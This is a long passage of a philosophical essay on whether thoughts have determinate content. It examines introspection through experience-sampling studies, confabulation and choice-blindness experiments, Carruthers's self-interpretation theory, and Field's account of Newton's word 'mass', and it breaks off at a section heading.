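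On this view, if Ruth's thought has an experience of its own that makes it determinate, that experience justifies her in believing that she has it. Without such an experience, she lacks that justification. But she can't tell from this which situation she is in. Smithies says much the same about other hard disputes over experience. One side may have the better justification but be unable to use it, and by ordinary standards the most reasonable response may be to suspend judgement.

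### Is "I am thinking about rabbits" secure?

A simpler reason to trust Ruth when she says what she is thinking about is that her thought can make itself true. If she thinks "I am thinking about rabbits", she is thereby thinking about rabbits. *Introspection, What?* (Schwitzgebel 2011) lists this among philosophers' attempts to explain self-knowledge without supposing that the mind monitors itself. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper also accepts that some judgments of this kind must be true, but holds that this shows little about how well people introspect. Someone who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore is also bound to be right, even if he is a poor observer of flags.

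Schwitzgebel also doubts that a report such as "I am thinking of a pink elephant" describes experience at all. Ruth can accept that she is thinking of a pink elephant without deciding whether she has an image of one, silent words or neither. His argument is mainly about what experience is like, so it gives little reason to doubt her reports of what she is thinking now. It gives more reason to doubt her reports of what she was thinking a minute ago, since making those reports doesn't make them true.

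But a thought that makes itself true does so on every interpretation, just as the sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true on every interpretation. Ruth can't be mistaken, but she hasn't ruled out that her thought is about rabbit stages. The judgement that exactly one interpretation is correct is a stronger claim, and merely thinking it doesn't make it true.

This kind of security isn't enough for Horgan and Tienson, because they hold that a report about content is also a report about experience. Such a report is therefore open to Schwitzgebel's doubts, and it concerns the kind of experience that participants in the Santa Cruz seminar disagreed about.

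Horgan himself accepts that introspection has limits. *Agentive Phenomenology and the Limits of Introspection* (2007) discusses the experience of acting freely. When Ruth raises her hand, it seems to her that she could have kept it down. Horgan held that we can't learn through introspection alone whether this experience would be misleading if earlier causes made everything that happens, including her decision, inevitable, even though the question is about what her experience represents.

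This question is harder to separate from the one about rabbits than Horgan needs it to be. Ruth can know that she is thinking about a rabbit just by thinking about one, whereas to say whether an experience of freedom is compatible with inevitable causes, she has to work out what would make it accurate in a situation she has probably never considered. But to tell whether her thought is about a rabbit or a rabbit stage, she also has to work out what would make it accurate, in terms she has probably never considered. Horgan can still hold that both experiences have determinate contents, but if introspection can't always reveal those contents, he needs another reason to believe they are determinate.

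## Sampling everyday experience for thoughts without words

If people's thoughts seem definite only because they put them into definite sentences, a thought without words shouldn't seem definite. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt believes that many people have such thoughts every day and find them definite. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) define the term as the experience of an explicit, differentiated thought that doesn't include words, images or any other symbols. By "explicit" they mean that the person knows what the thought is about, and by "differentiated" that she knows what she is thinking about it.

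### A beeper and an interview

Hurlburt began using beepers to study experience in the 1970s and calls his method descriptive experience sampling. A volunteer carries a beeper through an ordinary day, and it sounds in her earphone at random times.

1. At each beep, she tries to catch whatever was in her experience at the last undisturbed moment before it, and makes brief notes.
2. When she has about six such moments, she stops for the day.
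3. Within 24 hours, an investigator interviews her about each of them.
4. They repeat all this over several days, usually five to eight.

The interviews are partly training, because beginners tend to talk about what they usually think, or describe their surroundings instead of their experience. The investigator keeps bringing them back to the moment before the beep, and encourages them to set aside their theories about minds, such as that all thinking is in words. *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008), a reply to a critic, adds that investigators should ask about experience in general, because people who are asked what they were thinking are likely to report a thought even when they had none.

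One volunteer, identified as Evelyn, was on her second day of sampling. When the beeper sounded, she was on the couch holding a coffee mug and watching a television commercial for NetZero, an internet provider. She told the interviewer that she had been wondering how much cheaper it was than Cox Cable. The interviewer asked whether she had thought this in words, pictures or some other way. Evelyn raised her eyebrows, turned up her palms and said uncertainly that she was just thinking it. Asked about the mug, she said she always pays attention to it because it is crystal and she likes its weight. The interviewer treated this as a generalisation and asked whether she had been noticing the weight when the beeper sounded. Evelyn decided that she had been aware only of the comparison between the two companies.

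Another volunteer, Dorothy, was dragging her feet down a hallway and thinking, without words, that it sounded like an old lady. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, "it sounds like an old lady" described her thought more accurately than "I sound like an old lady" would have. If so, a thought without words can be definite enough for one of two very similar sentences to describe it better.

### How common are wordless thoughts?

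Heavey and Hurlburt sampled ten moments from each of 30 students selected from introductory psychology classes at a large American state university. Hurlburt and Akhter report that unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22 per cent of these moments. The proportion for individual students ranged from zero, for eight of them, to 80 per cent. About a quarter of the moments contained nothing that one could reasonably call a thought.

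Ten moments are too few to learn much about any one student. Someone who has wordless thoughts a tenth of the time would have about a one in three chance of reporting none. But if all the students had them 22 per cent of the time, we would expect only two or three to report none, so the differences between them are probably not just luck. The students might differ in how they think or in how they describe their thinking.

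People's beliefs about their inner lives often don't match their samples. Hurlburt and Heavey (2006), in *Descriptive Experience Sampling Codebook*, say many people who often have unsymbolized thoughts don't believe such thoughts are possible. At first they report that they were "saying" something to themselves, but they can't supply the words or describe the voice. Hurlburt and Akhter say investigators see this repeatedly, though they don't give a figure.

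In *Pristine Inner Experience* (2018), Brouwers, Heavey, Lapping-Carr and colleagues report a similar mismatch in reading. When 16 students read short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway, only about 3 per cent of their samples included an inner voice narrating the text, though many theorists assume that such a voice accompanies silent reading. The students often had visual images, and about a quarter of the samples included words of some kind, such as a particular word in the text or a comment on it. So people can probably follow a story without repeating it to themselves, although the words are on the page.

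Brain scans suggest that words that come to mind unprompted may also differ from words produced on request. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the ecological validity of thinking on demand*, scanned five people while they silently repeated words the experimenters gave them. After training the participants in sampling, the researchers scanned them again at rest, interrupting them with beeps. Activity in a part of the brain that processes sound fell when people repeated words on request but rose when inner speech occurred by itself. This is a good reason not to rely only on laboratory tasks, but five people is a small sample, and the scans don't show what anyone's words were about.

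More recently, psychologists have argued about whether some people have no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared people who reported a lot of inner speech with people who reported little. The second group did worse on a verbal memory test and judged rhymes more slowly and less accurately. Nedergaard and Lupyan concluded that some people lack inner speech entirely, but Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calls this conclusion unfounded. That seems fair, because having little inner speech could explain the same results. If people with no inner speech could be shown to exist, studying them would be a good way to test whether definite thoughts need inner words.

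### Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel on Melanie

In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman they called Melanie about her samples and then argued over how much to believe. *This kind of rosy yellow glow in my head* (2023), a blog post about the book, recounts one of the stranger samples. Melanie was saying something in an inner voice that felt almost like speaking, and she heard her own voice repeat "nice long time" several times, like an echo overlapping with it. Schwitzgebel first doubted that the echo had happened, then questioned its timing, since Melanie said she heard all the words in full although very little time had passed.

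The blogger finds this doubt excessive. The timing alone isn't a strong reason to disbelieve Melanie, because an experience can seem to last longer than it does. But that possibility also makes her report harder to check, since the interviewers couldn't expose a mistake just by showing that the words wouldn't fit into the time available.

Hurlburt thinks that many of people's early reports are wrong, but he is willing to believe a strange report if the person sticks to it through careful questioning. He avoids asking whether an experience was extremely faint or absent, because he doubts that anyone can reliably tell the difference. Schwitzgebel was much less willing to rely on interviews and repeatedly called for objective ways to study inner experience. Hurlburt accepted that these might be valuable but thought researchers would first need careful descriptions of the experiences they wanted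 to test.

Schwitzgebel's general doubts about introspection apply to untrained people, and training may remove some of their mistakes. But without an independent test, we can't easily tell whether Melanie was getting better at describing her experience or at giving the kind of answer her interviewers found clear. Schwitzgebel's doubts about the echo concern how she experienced the words, not what she meant by them.

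### Does the interview supply the thought?

It matters more for determinacy whether people supply the content of their thoughts afterwards. Evelyn might have had no definite thought at the beep and worked out a plausible one when she wrote her notes or spoke to the interviewer. Carruthers suggested in 1996 that people who report unsymbolized thoughts are quickly interpreting themselves without realising it.

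Hurlburt and Akhter admit that he could be right, but they ask why anyone would invent a thought without words. Many of their volunteers initially think such thoughts are impossible, and some are distressed to find themselves reporting them. Evelyn could have said she was talking to herself, which would have seemed much more natural.

This is a good reason to believe that Evelyn didn't experience any words. It is a weaker reason to believe her about what she was thinking, because comparing prices is an unsurprising thing to do during a commercial for an internet provider. She might have been right that there were no words and still have supplied the content of the thought herself.

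Hurlburt thinks that people sometimes report inner experiences they didn't have. Auxiliary Memory's *Are My Thoughts Like Your Thoughts?* (2026) quotes the American writer Michael Pollan's account of being one of his subjects, from Pollan's book *A World Appears* (2026). Hurlburt told Pollan that he didn't seem to have much inner experience. Pollan kept bringing up things that Hurlburt considered irrelevant to the moment of the beep, and Hurlburt suspected him of "backfilling moments empty of actual inner experience". Pollan was flabbergasted and a little defensive. Either Pollan sincerely described experiences he didn't have, or Hurlburt dismissed real ones despite his decades of practice.

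Investigators might also encourage people to report wordless thoughts. Hurlburt and Heavey advise investigators to reassure anxious volunteers that it is all right to have a thought and be unable to describe it. They also refer to people who are "not yet convinced" that unsymbolized thinking exists, which suggests that the investigator is already convinced. Hurlburt and Akhter acknowledge the danger of leading people and say they can't guarantee they have avoided it. They call for studies by independent investigators, since Hurlburt and his colleagues have carried out most of the existing ones.

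Some older evidence comes from people Hurlburt never met. In 1993 Monson and Hurlburt reread the reports from the old dispute about thoughts without images. They concluded that the subjects in the rival laboratories had mostly described the same experience, and that only the psychologists' interpretations differed. This makes it less likely that Hurlburt's interviews created the experience, but it doesn't show that his volunteers' thoughts were as definite as they say.

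### How definite was Evelyn's thought?

Evelyn described her thought several times. Hurlburt and Akhter say that her words changed but the meaning stayed the same. But three of her descriptions correspond to different questions, because at some prices those questions would have different answers.

| Evelyn's question, shortened | NetZero costs the same as Cox | NetZero costs a dollar less | NetZero costs half as much |
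|---|---|---|---|
| How much cheaper is it? | It isn't cheaper, so the question rests on a mistake | A dollar | Half the price |
| Is it actually cheaper? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it really that much cheaper? | No | Probably not | Probably |

Evelyn may have been asking herself one of these questions and describing it loosely, as people often do. Or she may have been wondering about the two prices with no fact about which question she was asking. Her thought would then be locally indeterminate, though still definitely about price and not speed. In Hurlburt and Akhter's published transcript, the interviewer doesn't ask which description was closest. Even if Evelyn had chosen one, she might have made the thought more definite in answering.

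Siewert describes a thought he had on his way to pay a restaurant bill, which was gone by the time he reached the cashier. He needed two long sentences to describe it. They compared the way his book made the world seem full of examples of its topic with the way new parenthood had made it seem full of babies. The philosopher William Robinson suspects that such an experience consists of a few key words, perhaps a vague sketch, and the satisfaction of having thought of something interesting. If so, Siewert may have added much of the detail when he wrote the sentences.

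Nobody in these examples says that the content of a thought was unsettled. The nearest case in Hurlburt and Heavey's codebook is partially worded speech, in which someone feels herself speaking but some words are missing. She may sense a gap for a two-syllable word without knowing which word it is. The word often turns out to be the one she expected, but occasionally it is quite different. She may still know what she means, as in their example of someone who knows that the missing words are about a gas leak.

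The codebook has no category for a thought that could have been either of two thoughts. It defines unsymbolized thinking as thinking "some particular, definite thought", so an investigator couldn't count an unsettled thought under that heading. The 22 per cent therefore measures how often the students reported definite thoughts without words, not what proportion of wordless thoughts are definite.

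If people sometimes reported unsettled thoughts, we would have more reason to trust their reports of definite ones, because they would seem able to notice the difference. Some reports of unsettled thoughts might be due to poor memory, but others would support local indeterminacy. If trained people never reported any, it might be because their thoughts were always definite or because they always filled in what was missing.

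### What wordless thoughts would show about determinacy

If Dorothy's report is accurate, her thought didn't get its definiteness from words she experienced. This counts against the suggestion that thoughts seem definite only because we hear definite sentences in our heads. But her report doesn't rule out words outside her experience, and Hurlburt and Akhter accept that all thinking might be in words at some deeper level. Hurlburt and Heavey also describe people who feel themselves speaking, with a rhythm and a meaning but no words. Perhaps an unsymbolized thought is a sentence someone has begun to prepare but hasn't yet put into words.

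In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique think that the possibility of unsymbolized thoughts matters to the debate about whether thinking has its own phenomenal character. It gives those who believe it does a case in which critics can't appeal to words or images. But Hurlburt and Akhter distinguish unsymbolized thinking from the experience of understanding that Strawson and Pitt describe. That experience accompanies words, as when Jacques follows the news, while an unsymbolized thought occurs without any. Someone could therefore believe in unsymbolized thinking and still doubt that Jacques has a special experience of understanding.

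Suppose Ruth is carrying a beeper when she sees the rabbit. An interviewer might find out that she was wondering, without words, whether it would eat the lettuces, and that she wasn't thinking about the fence. But he couldn't ask whether she was thinking about a rabbit or a rabbit stage without explaining what a rabbit stage is, and he would have spent days training her to set theories aside. If she answered "a rabbit", the rival interpretations would fit that answer too.

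## Experiments in which people misreport their reasons and attitudes

Nobody could check Evelyn's report that she was comparing prices, because nobody else could observe her experience just before the beep. Psychologists can partly avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they already know some of the answer. They might secretly influence somebody's choice or change its result. Schwitzgebel's doubts were mainly about what experience is like, but these experiments test whether people know why they acted and what they believe.

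### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

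In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were then asked to name a detergent and other items. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers the psychologists were trying to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

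Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly have caused them. They support this with a study in which 152 students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some students read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted an effect almost the same size as the one the others reported. If people explain their own experiences just as outsiders would, their explanations may be guesses too. Researchers have since investigated this possibility in language models.

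Nisbett and Wilson admit they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. They also think people are often right about their reasons. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study doesn't test introspection of a decision, because the study confuses the decision process with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing that she thought so because it came last. This is a fair criticism of people who cite the study as proof that introspection is worthless. But the shopper is still wrong if she denies that the pair's position made any difference.

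### An action begun by the other half of the brain

Some of the strangest explanations come from people whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerves between the halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. If a psychologist shows such a patient a picture far enough to the left of where the patient is looking, it reaches only the right half, which usually can't speak.

In the 1970s the American neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to one patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left. They then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere also controlled his speech, but it had not been shown the snow scene. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

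In a similar case, experimenters showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and he got up. When they asked him why, he said he was going to get a Coke. He was probably wrong about why he had stood up, but by the time he answered, he may really have intended to get a Coke.

Few people have had this operation, and their brains were unusual even before it. The cases show that someone can sincerely and fluently explain an action without knowing what caused it, but not how often people with intact brains do this.

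### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Nisbett and Wilson usually had to compare groups, because they couldn't tell which individual shoppers had chosen stockings for their position. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect individuals misreporting their reasons. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

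Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces were less alike.

Independent raters found people's explanations as confident, detailed and emotional for the swapped photographs as for the ones they had chosen. Some reasons fitted only the swapped face, such as praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

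Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a lightly glued slip of paper came away, reversing two of the statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

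When the participants read out their answers and explained them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed opinion. According to raters who didn't know the original answers, 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. People with stronger opinions noticed the reversals more often, but about a third went unnoticed even when the original answer was 1 or 9.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran similar experiments before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, trained magicians reversed some of the answers that 56 people had given. The participants had to justify 131 of the reversed answers, and detected 40 per cent of those reversals. In a much larger online version, participants left 55 per cent of 4,848 reversed answers uncorrected.

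Both groups then heard that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they didn't intend to vote for. Nobody in the street group changed their voting intention. Online, about 5 per cent did, which was not significantly more than in a group with unaltered answers. A similar Swedish experiment had shifted people's voting intentions, so the effect may depend on the election. But the Argentine result suggests that people can defend an opinion they don't hold without giving up the political loyalties that go with their real one.

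The online participants were also less confident in reversed answers than in their own, even when they didn't ask to correct them. Rieznik and colleagues think this shows that people unconsciously detected the change. A simpler explanation may be that the program always moved a reversed answer to just beyond the midpoint of the scale, so people with strong opinions were shown a lukewarm answer as their own.

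### Did people misunderstand, or play along?

People may also have understood the question differently from the psychologists. If someone hands you a photograph and asks why you chose this woman, you might think he wants to know what is attractive about her. "She has dark hair" is a good answer to that question, whatever made you pick the photograph you did. This helps to explain why people found reasons so easily, but not why they failed to say that they had chosen someone else.

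Participants in choice blindness experiments may notice that their choice has been swapped but not like to say so. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 77 students compared faces on a computer. For most of them, the computer seemed to crash halfway through, and an actor playing a researcher fixed it, either confidently or with obvious difficulty. At the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had seen him struggle said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11 per cent of those who had seen him do well. Experiments with 41 and 442 people found similar effects, though these wore off quickly. Participants seem to assume that experimenters don't make mistakes, which makes them less likely to report one.

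In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), psychologists in Tübingen told participants about the swaps at the end of the experiment and asked them to identify the trials with swaps. In an experiment with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they seldom picked a trial without a swap. Several said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when a swap occurred, even if they didn't report it, which suggests surprise.

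Someone who knows that she is explaining a choice she didn't make is playing along rather than confabulating. But when the Tübingen psychologists tested 23 other people with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported. The task with colour photographs was also unusual, because people had to guess which picture had received a higher rating in a competition, so accepting the other picture didn't commit them to a false claim about their own taste. The psychologists acknowledge that face-to-face card tricks may work differently. Earlier studies therefore probably treated some unreported swaps as unnoticed when people had in fact noticed them, but it is hard to say how many.

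*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which an expert helped participants describe how they had made some of their choices. With this guidance, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Marchant and colleagues put the figure at 33 per cent without this guidance.

Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but think we can become aware of it with the right method. Their result is encouraging for Hurlburt, who also relies on careful interviews. But while it shows that people guided by an interviewer knew which face they had chosen, it can't show that they were right about why. They may also have remembered the choice better simply because they had described it at length.

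### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

These experiments leave it unclear why people who misreport their reasons don't feel as if they are guessing. Carruthers, who suggested that people with wordless thoughts might be interpreting themselves, has a theory that explains this. He calls it the interpretive sensory-access theory. In outline, it says:

1. We have a single mental faculty for working out what people think, want and intend, and we use it on ourselves as well as on others.
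2. This faculty has access to sensory information, including mental images and inner speech, but no direct access to our judgements, decisions or intentions.
3. We therefore have to work out our own attitudes from this sensory information, together with our circumstances and behaviour.
4. We do this quickly and unconsciously, and become aware only of the result.
5. The faculty works on the assumption that people know their own minds directly, so the result seems to us like direct knowledge.

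Carruthers argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) that we know our own thoughts the same way we know other people's, except that we have some extra sensory information to interpret, such as our own inner speech. The patient who stood up had no inner speech about the instruction to walk. He found himself on his feet, and getting a Coke was a likely reason for standing up.

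Peters (2017) explains how Carruthers uses experiments to challenge our impression that we know our attitudes without interpreting ourselves. People in the experiments had interpreted themselves without realising it, so this impression is poor evidence that we know our attitudes directly.

That argument seems right, but it doesn't show that we always interpret ourselves. We might know many of our attitudes directly and interpret ourselves only when direct knowledge is unavailable. Someone who forgets part of a story may fill the gap with a plausible guess and believe she remembers it, but this doesn't mean she never remembers anything.

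If Carruthers is right, his theory could explain why thoughts seem determinate. When Ruth's husband says that he is going to the bank, she takes him to mean the place with the money, and it doesn't occur to her that he could mean the side of the river. Suppose she interprets her own silent sentence "There's a rabbit in the garden" in the same way. She would be aware of only one interpretation and would take it for something she knew directly. Her thought would seem to have one definite content even if nothing settled which of several contents it had.

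Carruthers's theory improves on the suggestion that thoughts seem definite just because we put them into definite sentences. That suggestion does not easily explain why a thought seems definite when the sentence is ambiguous, as in "Visiting relatives can be boring". On Carruthers's theory, Ruth would use the context to settle on one meaning before becoming aware of the other.

But Carruthers doesn't conclude that thoughts are indeterminate. He thinks we have real judgements and intentions, which we sometimes interpret correctly and sometimes misinterpret. He also allows that we need much less interpretation to know what we are seeing, so if Ruth sees the animal as a rabbit, she may be aware of this fairly directly.

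### What are people mistaken about?

People can also misreport their past opinions. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell persuaded people to write essays against their own views. Many of the writers then changed their minds, but when asked what they had believed a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along.

| Experiment | What people got wrong | What they may have known |
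|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | What influenced their choice | That one pair now seemed better to them |
| Patient who stood up | Why he had stood up | That he now intended to get a Coke |
| Swapped faces | Which face they had chosen, and why | What they now liked about the face in front of them |
| Essays against their own views | What they had believed a week earlier | What they now believed |
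| Reversed moral statements | What they had answered a few minutes earlier, and perhaps what they believed | What they were now arguing |

None of these experiments shows that people were wrong about what they were thinking as they spoke. A shopper who praised the fabric was presumably thinking about the fabric. The psychologists have to assume something like this, because they can say that "because she had dark hair" fits the wrong photograph only if they take the speaker to mean dark hair.

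Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have, and that people usually know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They thought this knowledge helps explain our mistakes, because we confuse knowing what is in our minds with knowing how it got there.

Anyone who uses these experiments as evidence against felt determinacy therefore also has to assume that we find out what we are thinking now by the same kind of interpretation we use to explain our choices, and that this interpretation would give a definite answer even if the thought had no definite content.

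The experiments give some support to the claim that people invent definite answers. People gave clear reasons for preferring one of several identical pairs of stockings, and they justified choices they hadn't made as confidently as choices they had. But these answers were about reasons, and it doesn't follow that people would invent the content of a current thought as readily.

There is less evidence that we use the same kind of interpretation in both cases. People in these experiments misreported their reasons and attitudes because the real cause was hidden from them, or because someone gave them misleading evidence about what they had done. When Ruth says to herself that there is a rabbit in the garden, her silent words are much better evidence of what she is thinking. A psychologist could mislead her in a comparable way only by changing what she seemed to hear herself say.

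In a 2014 experiment by the Swedish psychologist Andreas Lind and his colleagues, people named colours aloud while wearing headphones, which sometimes played a recording of them saying a different colour. If the timing was right, they often failed to notice and took the recorded word to be the one they had just said. This suggests that we know what we have said partly by listening to ourselves. The participants were mistaken about which word they had said, but they may still have known which colour they meant.

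A more direct test would use ambiguous remarks. Psychologists could ask people to write down whatever they were thinking. The psychologists would then pick out the sentences with two meanings, tell each writer a story that made one of the meanings more natural, and ask what the writer had meant. If people's answers depended on the story but they were as certain as usual, this would be evidence that they had supplied the meaning afterwards. The psychologists would have to ask very soon after the writing, because some people might only have forgotten what they meant.

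Even then, the experiment would be about differences like the one between visiting relatives and having relatives visit, not the one between rabbits and rabbit stages.

### Does a false report require a definite attitude?

One could even use these experiments to defend determinacy. The argument would be:

1. People in the experiments gave false reports of their own attitudes.
2. A report of an attitude can be false only if the person's real attitude is different.
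3. So these people had real attitudes, which differed from the ones they reported.

We naturally think of confabulation as telling a false story about one's own mind, which suggests that there was a true one to tell.

Somebody who thinks that attitudes are often indeterminate can point out that the psychologists knew which photograph a person had pointed at, which number she had circled, and where the stockings were on the table. These facts are enough to show that she was wrong about what she had chosen or what had influenced her, even if she had no definite attitude.

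He can also deny that someone who misreports an attitude must really have a different one. Someone who says a borderline shade is definitely red is wrong, but the shade isn't definitely orange either. Similarly, a woman who says she has always been firmly in favour of monitoring e-mail might be wrong because nothing settled which side she was on.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that the opinions people failed to defend were never real attitudes, because this would mean that about half of all Swedes had no articulated attitudes about the most prominent moral issues of the day. But that could be true, since many people may have no settled view about a question until somebody asks them. This would be local indeterminacy, and it would be more plausible for some attitudes than for others. The voters in Buenos Aires who accepted reversed opinions but stayed loyal to their candidate, for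 example, seem to have had a fairly definite preference about the election.

The argument from false reports works better against Rosenberg, who says that thoughts aren't about anything, because a false report must at least have truth conditions. Quine's followers can accept that the reports have truth conditions. The same reports are also false on a permuted interpretation, so Quine's followers can agree with the psychologists about every mistake people made in these experiments without accepting that any report had exactly one correct interpretation.

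## Concepts that are indeterminate in places

Some of the people who defended reversed opinions may have had no settled view until somebody asked them. A concept can be unsettled in a similar way. It may apply clearly to everything its users have come across, while nothing about those users determines how it applies to something new. The history of science gives good examples, because we now know things that the people who used the words did not.

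### Newton's word "mass"

In 1973 the American philosopher Hartry Field argued that Isaac Newton's word "mass" did not refer to exactly one quantity. Newton believed that a body's mass stays the same however fast the body moves, and that its mass times its velocity is its momentum. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, no quantity has both of these features, but two quantities have one each:

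- A body's proper mass, *m*, is the mass that someone moving along with it would measure. It doesn't depend on how fast the body moves relative to anyone else.
- Its relativistic mass, *M*, is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. This increases with the body's speed relative to whoever is measuring it.

A body with proper mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a relativistic mass *M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newton had no way of noticing the difference, because even at the speed the Earth goes round the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, the two quantities differ by only about one part in 200 million.

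| Sentence | If "mass" means proper mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving | True | False |
| If two bodies are moving side by side, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True |

Newton would have accepted all three sentences. Field thinks nothing about Newton or his use of the word makes one quantity a better candidate than the other, so he says that "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. So Newton was right about the bodies moving side by side, but his claim about momentum was neither true nor false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument as less sweeping than those for indeterminacy in general, such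 as Kripke's about "quus".

Words with indeterminate reference, like "mass", may be fairly rare. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but he thinks that what the terms refer to is usually determinate anyway. If a single quantity had fitted everything Newton believed about mass, it wouldn't have mattered which of those beliefs defined the word. It mattered only because, in relativity, no single quantity fits them all.

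Most physicists now use "mass" to mean proper mass, but this doesn't show that Newton meant proper mass. Physicists settled on this usage long after he died, and earlier in the twentieth century many of them also spoke of relativistic mass. They had good reasons for their choice, but those reasons came from a theory that Newton didn't know.

The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn disagreed with Field in a different way. If we apply Einstein's theory only to slow-moving bodies, we get equations that look like Newton's. *Meaning spaces* quotes Kuhn as saying that these equations "are not Newton's Laws". He thought that some statements of an old theory can't be expressed in the language of its successor. He also thought that most of Quine's arguments could be used to support this conclusion, so that an old scientific term might have no correct translation, rather than the several that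 Quine would say it had.

On Kuhn's view, Newton's thoughts about mass might have been perfectly definite, because he could have been thinking of a quantity with both of the features he believed mass had. But if no such quantity exists, it is hard to see how he could have said anything true about the mass of a cannonball. Field's account has the advantage that Newton was right about most of what he seems to have been right about.

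### Silver birds and jade

The American philosopher Mark Wilson described another kind of case in 1982. An isolated tribe, whom he calls Druids, have a word for birds but have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies in, they exclaim at the great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. If they had first found the aeroplane lying in the jungle, they would have taken it for a house and never called aeroplanes birds. In either case, they would feel they were using the word as they always had.

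The Druids resemble Dennett's tribe, whose earlier use of "glug" didn't settle whether it applied to acetylene. Wilson adds that an accident can settle such a question without anybody noticing that the question existed. One could reply that "bird" always meant a kind of animal, and that the Druids made a mistake or changed its meaning when they saw the aeroplane. We may be inclined to say this because our own word developed differently.

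Jade is a similar case. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before a similar-looking stone, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma in large amounts in the eighteenth century. People called both stones jade. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that they are different minerals. English speakers went on using "jade" for both, but they could have decided that only nephrite was real jade, much as they don't count fool's gold as gold.

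Suppose an Englishwoman in 1850 had a jadeite bracelet and thought it was jade. Her thought was true if "jade" already meant any stone with a certain look and toughness, but false if it meant the mineral that the ancient carvings were made of. Perhaps nothing about her or her neighbours settled which it meant. She would hardly have hesitated, since she had no idea that there were two meanings to choose between.

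### Do people notice when others mean something different?

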